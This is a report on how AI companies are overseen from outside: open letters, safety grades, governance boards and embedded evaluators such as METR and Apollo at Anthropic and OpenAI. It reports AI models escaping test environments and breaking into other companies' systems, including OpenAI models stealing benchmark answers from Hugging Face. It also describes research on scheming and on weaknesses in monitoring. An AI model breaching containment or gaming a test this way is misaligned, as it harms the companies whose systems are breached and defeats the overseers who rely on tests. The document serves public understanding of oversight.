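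The letter also divided researchers. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted attention from the companies responsible for them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had partly wanted to make it possible to talk publicly about the risk of extinction, and the letter probably helped with that. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", but did not ask anyone to halt any work.

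In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of the same three companies asked more concretely for companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from such terms the month before, after press reports about them. In 2025, California passed a law that protects some whistleblowers at frontier companies. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

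### Asking governments instead

Letter writers have increasingly addressed governments. In September 2024 a group of scientists asked each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents, and proposed an international body in the long term (Fortune, 2024). A year later 200 experts and former politicians called for international "red lines" by 2026, forbidding, for example, AI that can copy itself without human involvement. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, scientists might publish standards for verifying such limits, and a binding treaty could follow. Governments had not agreed on a treaty by early December 2026.

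The Future of Life Institute published its broadest appeal on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. Only governments could enforce such a prohibition, and none has adopted one.

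On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

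They worried that AI would soon automate AI research, so that systems improved faster than anyone could understand or control them. A recent accident had added to the alarm, when two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

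The employees asked the US government, not their companies, to act. They wanted it to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the letter, each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to every company at once, and a way to verify compliance. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also mentioned antitrust law. The US Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' society shows why rivals might want government approval before they agree to slow down together.

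thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a rough estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the staff of Google DeepMind. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic supported the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The letter was therefore an appeal by part of the industry and its managers together, and nobody who signed threatened to leave. That made it easy to sign, but it left unused the one lever the employees hold directly.

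Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected to its opening, which mentions a "dramatically better future" before any risk. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but argued that blunter wording would have cost signatures. Both may be right, because the organisers won over people who opposed a pause by asking only for preparations, but also gave companies something to endorse without changing their plans. The Future of Life Institute had already noticed that companies attached so many conditions to their support for a pause that none would have to pause first.

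By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, and the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer had cited it in calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes the accord's measures as voluntary, with no formal enforcement mechanism. The letter may have helped bring about the accord, but so may the summer's incidents.

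About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, responded to those incidents with the October letter, which asked for an international body to set containment standards, or rules for keeping a model inside its test environment. Developers would report every significant failure to the body, which would eventually make the failures public. In the meantime, the scientists wanted companies to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the authors had consulted people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). LeCun did not sign, and has attributed the incidents mainly to poor engineering.

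The scientists considered voluntary commitments by the companies insufficient. They proposed a body that would write standards and keep records, and they wanted governments to provide formal oversight. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" with similar functions. No such body existed as of early December.

Campaign groups want states to do the enforcing too. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others in asking the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. Some of these groups already judge AI companies from outside, and they evidently don't think their own judgments will be enough.

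### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. According to a summary of the July 2026 edition, the purpose is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Russell, then graded each company in each area against absolute standards. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

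The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, with 4.3 for an A+. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
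| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and six of the nine companies failed.

The Future of Life Institute is independent of the companies it rates by most measures. Elon Musk supported it early on, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, was an early investor in DeepMind, but most of its money comes from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, made in 2021. The institute gave Musk's company xAI an F. Its ratings are less separate from its own campaigning, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence.

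It is hard to find a company that changed course because of a grade. Meta's score rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and handle dangerous capabilities. But several companies published or expanded such frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and a legal deadline is a stronger motive than a poor grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their most demanding commitment, to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place.

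Some companies care more about their grade than others. When a reporter asked the companies to comment on the institute's December 2025 grades, xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other seven did not respond immediately, according to the report on LexisNexis. A poor grade could still matter to a researcher choosing between job offers, or to a cautious business customer. Sullivan's grades for companies in South Africa became influential when universities and pension funds began to base their investments on them. No large investor or customer is known to have used the Index this way.

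The reviewers also depend on what companies disclose. In the July edition, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Later that month, it announced that its models had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face.

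## Outsiders given power by AI companies, 2020–2026

Outsiders can learn more than the AI Safety Index's reviewers do if a company lets them into its offices. They can overrule its managers if it gives them votes or agrees by contract to follow their decisions. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all tried arrangements like these. In each case the company or its founders wrote the terms, so it matters a great deal who can change them.

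### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, suggested that something like a supreme court could settle the hardest disputes over what people may post. Facebook's Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. The company, since renamed Meta, chose the four co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. The founding members included law professors, journalists, human rights advocates and a former prime minister of Denmark.

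Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases too. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling within seven days unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond publicly but can reject them.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up as newsworthy. That June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta took the video down but refused to suspend him. Cambodia's government meanwhile barred 22 of the board's members from the country, so it evidently thought the board had some influence.

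The board rules on very few posts. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. Complying with each decision requires little of Meta, which helps to explain why the company does it. Zuckerberg still makes the major choices. In January 2025 he ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to stop him, and in April it complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

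Meta is also the sole funder of the trust that pays the board. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid or dismiss a member over a ruling it dislikes, but it can let the money run out.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had far more power on paper. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's directors, that could take investors' money. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

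In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: its chief executive, Sam Altman; its president, Greg Brockman; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

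Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, heard the news shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board.

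Nobody disputed that OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman. But the staff could make the company nearly worthless by leaving, and the board could not make them stay. People often cite researchers' freedom to leave as a check on AI companies, but here the staff used it to defeat the board, which was meant to be the check. The staff were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion would probably have collapsed without him.

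The directors also handled Altman's removal badly. They had no settled successor and did not explain themselves to the people they needed to persuade. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". If the directors had published good evidence on the first day, they might have kept some of the staff's support, so the episode doesn't prove that a board can never remove a popular chief executive.

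OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the company's shares and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change but allowed it on conditions, one of which was that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could stop the release of a model. The committee's power therefore rests partly on a promise to two state governments, which makes it harder for OpenAI to withdraw it quietly.

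### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the OpenAI crisis. The trust has up to five trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company. It owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise in steps, as time passed and the company raised more money, until the trust chose a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

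The trust appointed the technology executive Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. They have to work through directors, who may disagree with them once appointed. Anthropic's scaling policy has required its board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but not to get its approval.

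The 2023 terms also let shareholders amend the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required share rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong. The supermajority requirement protects the trustees in a quarrel with one big investor, but much less in a crisis like OpenAI's, when founders, employees and investors might all want the same thing.

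### The September pledges

Boards and trustees usually rely on managers for information. Independent evaluators can gather their own, but until recently most of them tested models from outside the company, often shortly before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has argued since January 2025 that such testing is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

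An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The idea spread quickly after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes were sound. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did.

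Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. That month's White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed its signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI later presented its own programme as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz says this may well be true, but that Altman had promised much more than the accord required.

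### Five conditions and a checklist

The evaluators responded with terms of their own. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator has the last word on its report.
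- Variety. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Openness. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may cut material only through a time-limited process, to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
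- Protection from retaliation. A company should not sue evaluators over an unflattering result, and their funding should survive one.
- Access. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories work for the organisations that would carry out the evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They know what an evaluator needs, and they would also benefit from better access and steadier funding.

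The forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. It includes a checklist on matters such as who paid, what the evaluator could see, and whether the evaluator's staff had ties to the company, so readers can judge how far to trust the result. Nobody penalises an evaluator that fills in the checklist badly or a company that refuses the standard's terms, and the letter's signatories want such conditions to become enforceable.

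On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture had also agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and to help its clients adopt it, which looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the forum wanted to rule out.

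### METR at Anthropic

METR already had some record of publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the evidence in the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's reviewers wrote that they would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had had only Anthropic's evidence.

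Embedding staff at Anthropic gave METR a closer look at the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people had company equipment, workspace and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

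The resulting report came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

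They estimated that Anthropic, with AI now doing much of the work, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, explains that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it gave outsiders a different impression, and it took someone who had read both versions to show how close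 the estimate was to two.

METR could publish that comparison, but much of its other evidence stayed secret. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require cuts within categories that the two agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture (Сизов 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut.

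METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair worry, especially for anyone who fears a race. But readers have to take METR's word for its most important conclusions, because they cannot check whether another analyst would draw the same ones.

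### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They plan to examine whether training rewards scheming, whether safety tests bring it out, and whether models try it while OpenAI's own staff are using them. They will also ask whether OpenAI would notice signs of it in a model's written reasoning.

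METR agreed to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR can choose what to investigate, within limits agreed with OpenAI. Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave METR access to test its internal monitoring, and METR found several weaknesses.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this arrangement is "not comparable"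 to employee-level access.

Goodfire builds tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics soon compared the programme with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

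OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people whom the company has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Each group may have deep access for the questions it is studying, but a bank examiner who could open only the files chosen for one question would have trouble noticing a problem in another department.

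### How the terms compare

Three of the arrangements have published terms detailed enough to set side by side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much faster the company is improving its models | Whether models covertly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's own tests catch bad behaviour |
| Duration | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
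| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews | Approved staff, with limits on publishing what they say | No interviews listed in the terms |
| What the company can cut | Agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |

Both companies have a good variety of assessors. OpenAI has four. Anthropic has METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and in October Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

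METR and Transluce are the most independent of these organisations, since neither takes payment from the company it is examining. Free computing is a smaller favour than payment, and an evaluator could hardly work without it. Accenture and Goodfire have closer commercial ties.

The rules on publication differ more. The forum's letter allows cuts to protect intellectual property, so Anthropic's heavy redactions may well comply with its wording. Transluce's agreement is stricter. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing anything about that model, even though outsiders know least about unreleased models. However, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, and Transluce can take a complaint there directly, bypassing OpenAI's managers. The committee can then act on findings the public never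 sees.

Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumor as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Anthropic's access terms are close to what the forum asked for, and OpenAI's are not. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to check, because a company that disliked a report could let the arrangement lapse without suing anyone. METR is at least well funded. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

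### Employees who talk to outsiders

The forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention the employees who confide in them, though employees have more to lose. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future, much more capable systems, and Izmailov had also spent time on safety.

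In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety and preparedness that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He said sharing such drafts had been normal at OpenAI. He had earlier written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign governments and had shared it with board members. According to him, the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of just warning him.

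OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure, and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. No neutral public account settles the matter. Companies need rules that stop staff from passing secrets to rivals, but a researcher who asks an outside expert for advice may break the same rules. An employee who remembers the case might reasonably hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator, especially if the company keeps a list of who is allowed to.

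Embedding could make this easier, because the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements and sit in the same building. It also helps that Anthropic invited its staff to treat METR's people as colleagues. OpenAI employees who are not on the approved list can still approach Apollo's team, but the team must tell OpenAI before any serious conversation.

### Donors and job offers

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators are independent enough of the industry. In two posts he argues that billionaires with AI money, their foundations and a steady exchange of staff tie the forum's members to the companies they judge. After the first post, people involved in the forum referred him to the rules in AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in those rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

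One question on the checklist is whether any evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, a leading American journal, counts interests from the four years before an author submits a paper.

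The standard also requires that the company under evaluation does not control the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He also objects that donors to evaluators may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

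The evaluators have partly addressed concerns about their independence. The job talks are public because METR disclosed them in its own report, outside the checklist. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it rents space in a research centre that hosts some of those people. Transluce publishes a policy on independence, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report, and its correction of the August one, are evidence that such ties have not silenced it.

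Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't remove the motive for bias. A rule that anyone negotiating a job with a company must step aside would easily close the gap over job offers. The harder problem is that few qualified people have never worked for a frontier company, lived among its staff or taken money from someone who got rich from AI. An evaluator that excluded everyone with such ties might avoid conflicts of interest but be unable to understand the evidence. Accounting had a similar shortage of reviewers before Enron.

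### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute for AI auditing, and his co-authors proposed AI assurance levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information, which is roughly the best that outside evaluators were already doing. At AAL-2, they see far more private information, check more of the company's statements themselves, and examine the organisation as well as its models.

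At higher levels, auditors take less on trust. At AAL-4, they would check continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them, and governments could rely on the results in a treaty. Brundage and his colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced. The top two levels need methods that nobody has yet developed.

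Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit AAL-1. So does most of Apollo Research's pilot, though its four months of work at several stages of development go somewhat beyond that level. METR's work at Anthropic is nearest to AAL-2. METR drew on interviews, internal data and a confidential report, and found a misleading emphasis in the public report. But the work addressed one main question, and the evaluators could not show outsiders most of the evidence. None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-3, because the company can decide what to hand over and the evaluators would have no sure way to notice something missing.

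### What the company can take back

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter post written before the October arrangement began. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

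Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who has legal power to demand documents, can recommend penalties, and cannot be dismissed by the bank. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, it could say so in public, subject to redactions, but it could not stop the company from training a model. That would not make METR useless, because a company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why to its staff, its customers and the politicians who heard its pledge, and the explanation would be awkward if the evaluators had just found a problem.

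This works only if people notice the expulsion. In an earlier exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that a company could leave without METR telling anyone, and that METR depends on good relations with the participants. The newer agreements are better because evaluators can describe their terms and refusals openly, but these agreements have end dates. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, and OpenAI could decide that one pilot was enough.

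Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. Companies and donors can provide more money and better access. Making a company act on a finding is harder, and the evaluators' agreements give them no means to do it. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

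## What an independent body could do to a frontier AI company now

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish some of what they find, but they can't make either company act on it. Suppose that in December 2026 an outside panel of scientists concludes that a company's next large training run should not start. The panel chooses its own members and is funded by foundations that own no AI shares. Its chances of stopping the run depend on the company. One company has let the panel's staff in on terms like METR's at Anthropic, another has refused, and a third is in another country and publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters) for anyone to download.

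### Trying to stop a training run

The panel has to find out that a run is coming. Its staff inside the first company could probably see one being prepared, since METR's team at Anthropic studied internal figures on computing power and interviewed employees. But the panel's staff would have signed confidentiality agreements, so the panel might know about a run it could not mention in public.

Outsiders learn of a company's training plans much later than insiders do. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data.) The public learned of the plan on 30 November, when the company announced that it had postponed the work. A panel could watch for new data centres and big electricity contracts, but these do not show which model a company will train, or when.

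The companies' accidents are just as hard to see from outside. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins that AI models carried out in 2026 if the companies had kept quiet. Anthropic learned of its own only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement in July. Its models had got into the systems of three other firms because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access.

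With the developer abroad, the panel would probably learn of the run when the finished model appeared for download.

The panel then needs a standard that other people will accept. It can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to base its case on the previous model, the company's security and the speed of recent progress. Judging the company by its own safety policy would embarrass it most, but Anthropic removed most of its promise to hold off training from its policy in February.

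Well-informed people also disagree about how much danger is too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the opposing view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and it wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. A panel that shared Amodei's view would probably let a careful company go ahead, while one that shared Lifland's would object to nearly every run.

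The standard may have to be stricter for open weights. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers often cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Ball thought the benefits of such models probably outweighed the added risk, but said this could change.

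Only the company can carry out the panel's decision. At a company like Anthropic, the panel could appeal to the directors, most of whom are appointed by a trust with no financial stake in the company, and the directors could tell the managers to wait. OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can stop the release of a model, but release comes after training. The panel would have to write to OpenAI as any outsider would. In the third case, the panel could approach the developer's government, which might regard the model as a national success.

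If a company did agree, the panel would have to check that it kept its word. The agreement would also need careful wording, because a company can postpone pretraining and still improve an existing model with reinforcement learning. Ball points out that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly, and concludes that rules should cover a firm and all its research practices because models change too often to be regulated individually. Embedded staff could check the company's records of computing use against the agreement for as long as the company let them stay. At the second company, the panel would have to rely on leaks.

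If a company refused, the panel could withdraw its staff and publish its conclusion, leaving out anything covered by the confidentiality terms. September's voluntary White House accord would not help much. Its signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

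Embedded evaluators make it almost certain that someone would notice a breach, but they don't increase the consequences for the company, which would still be some bad publicity and perhaps a few resignations.

### The run that Anthropic put off

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that the company could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few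 months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, since Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

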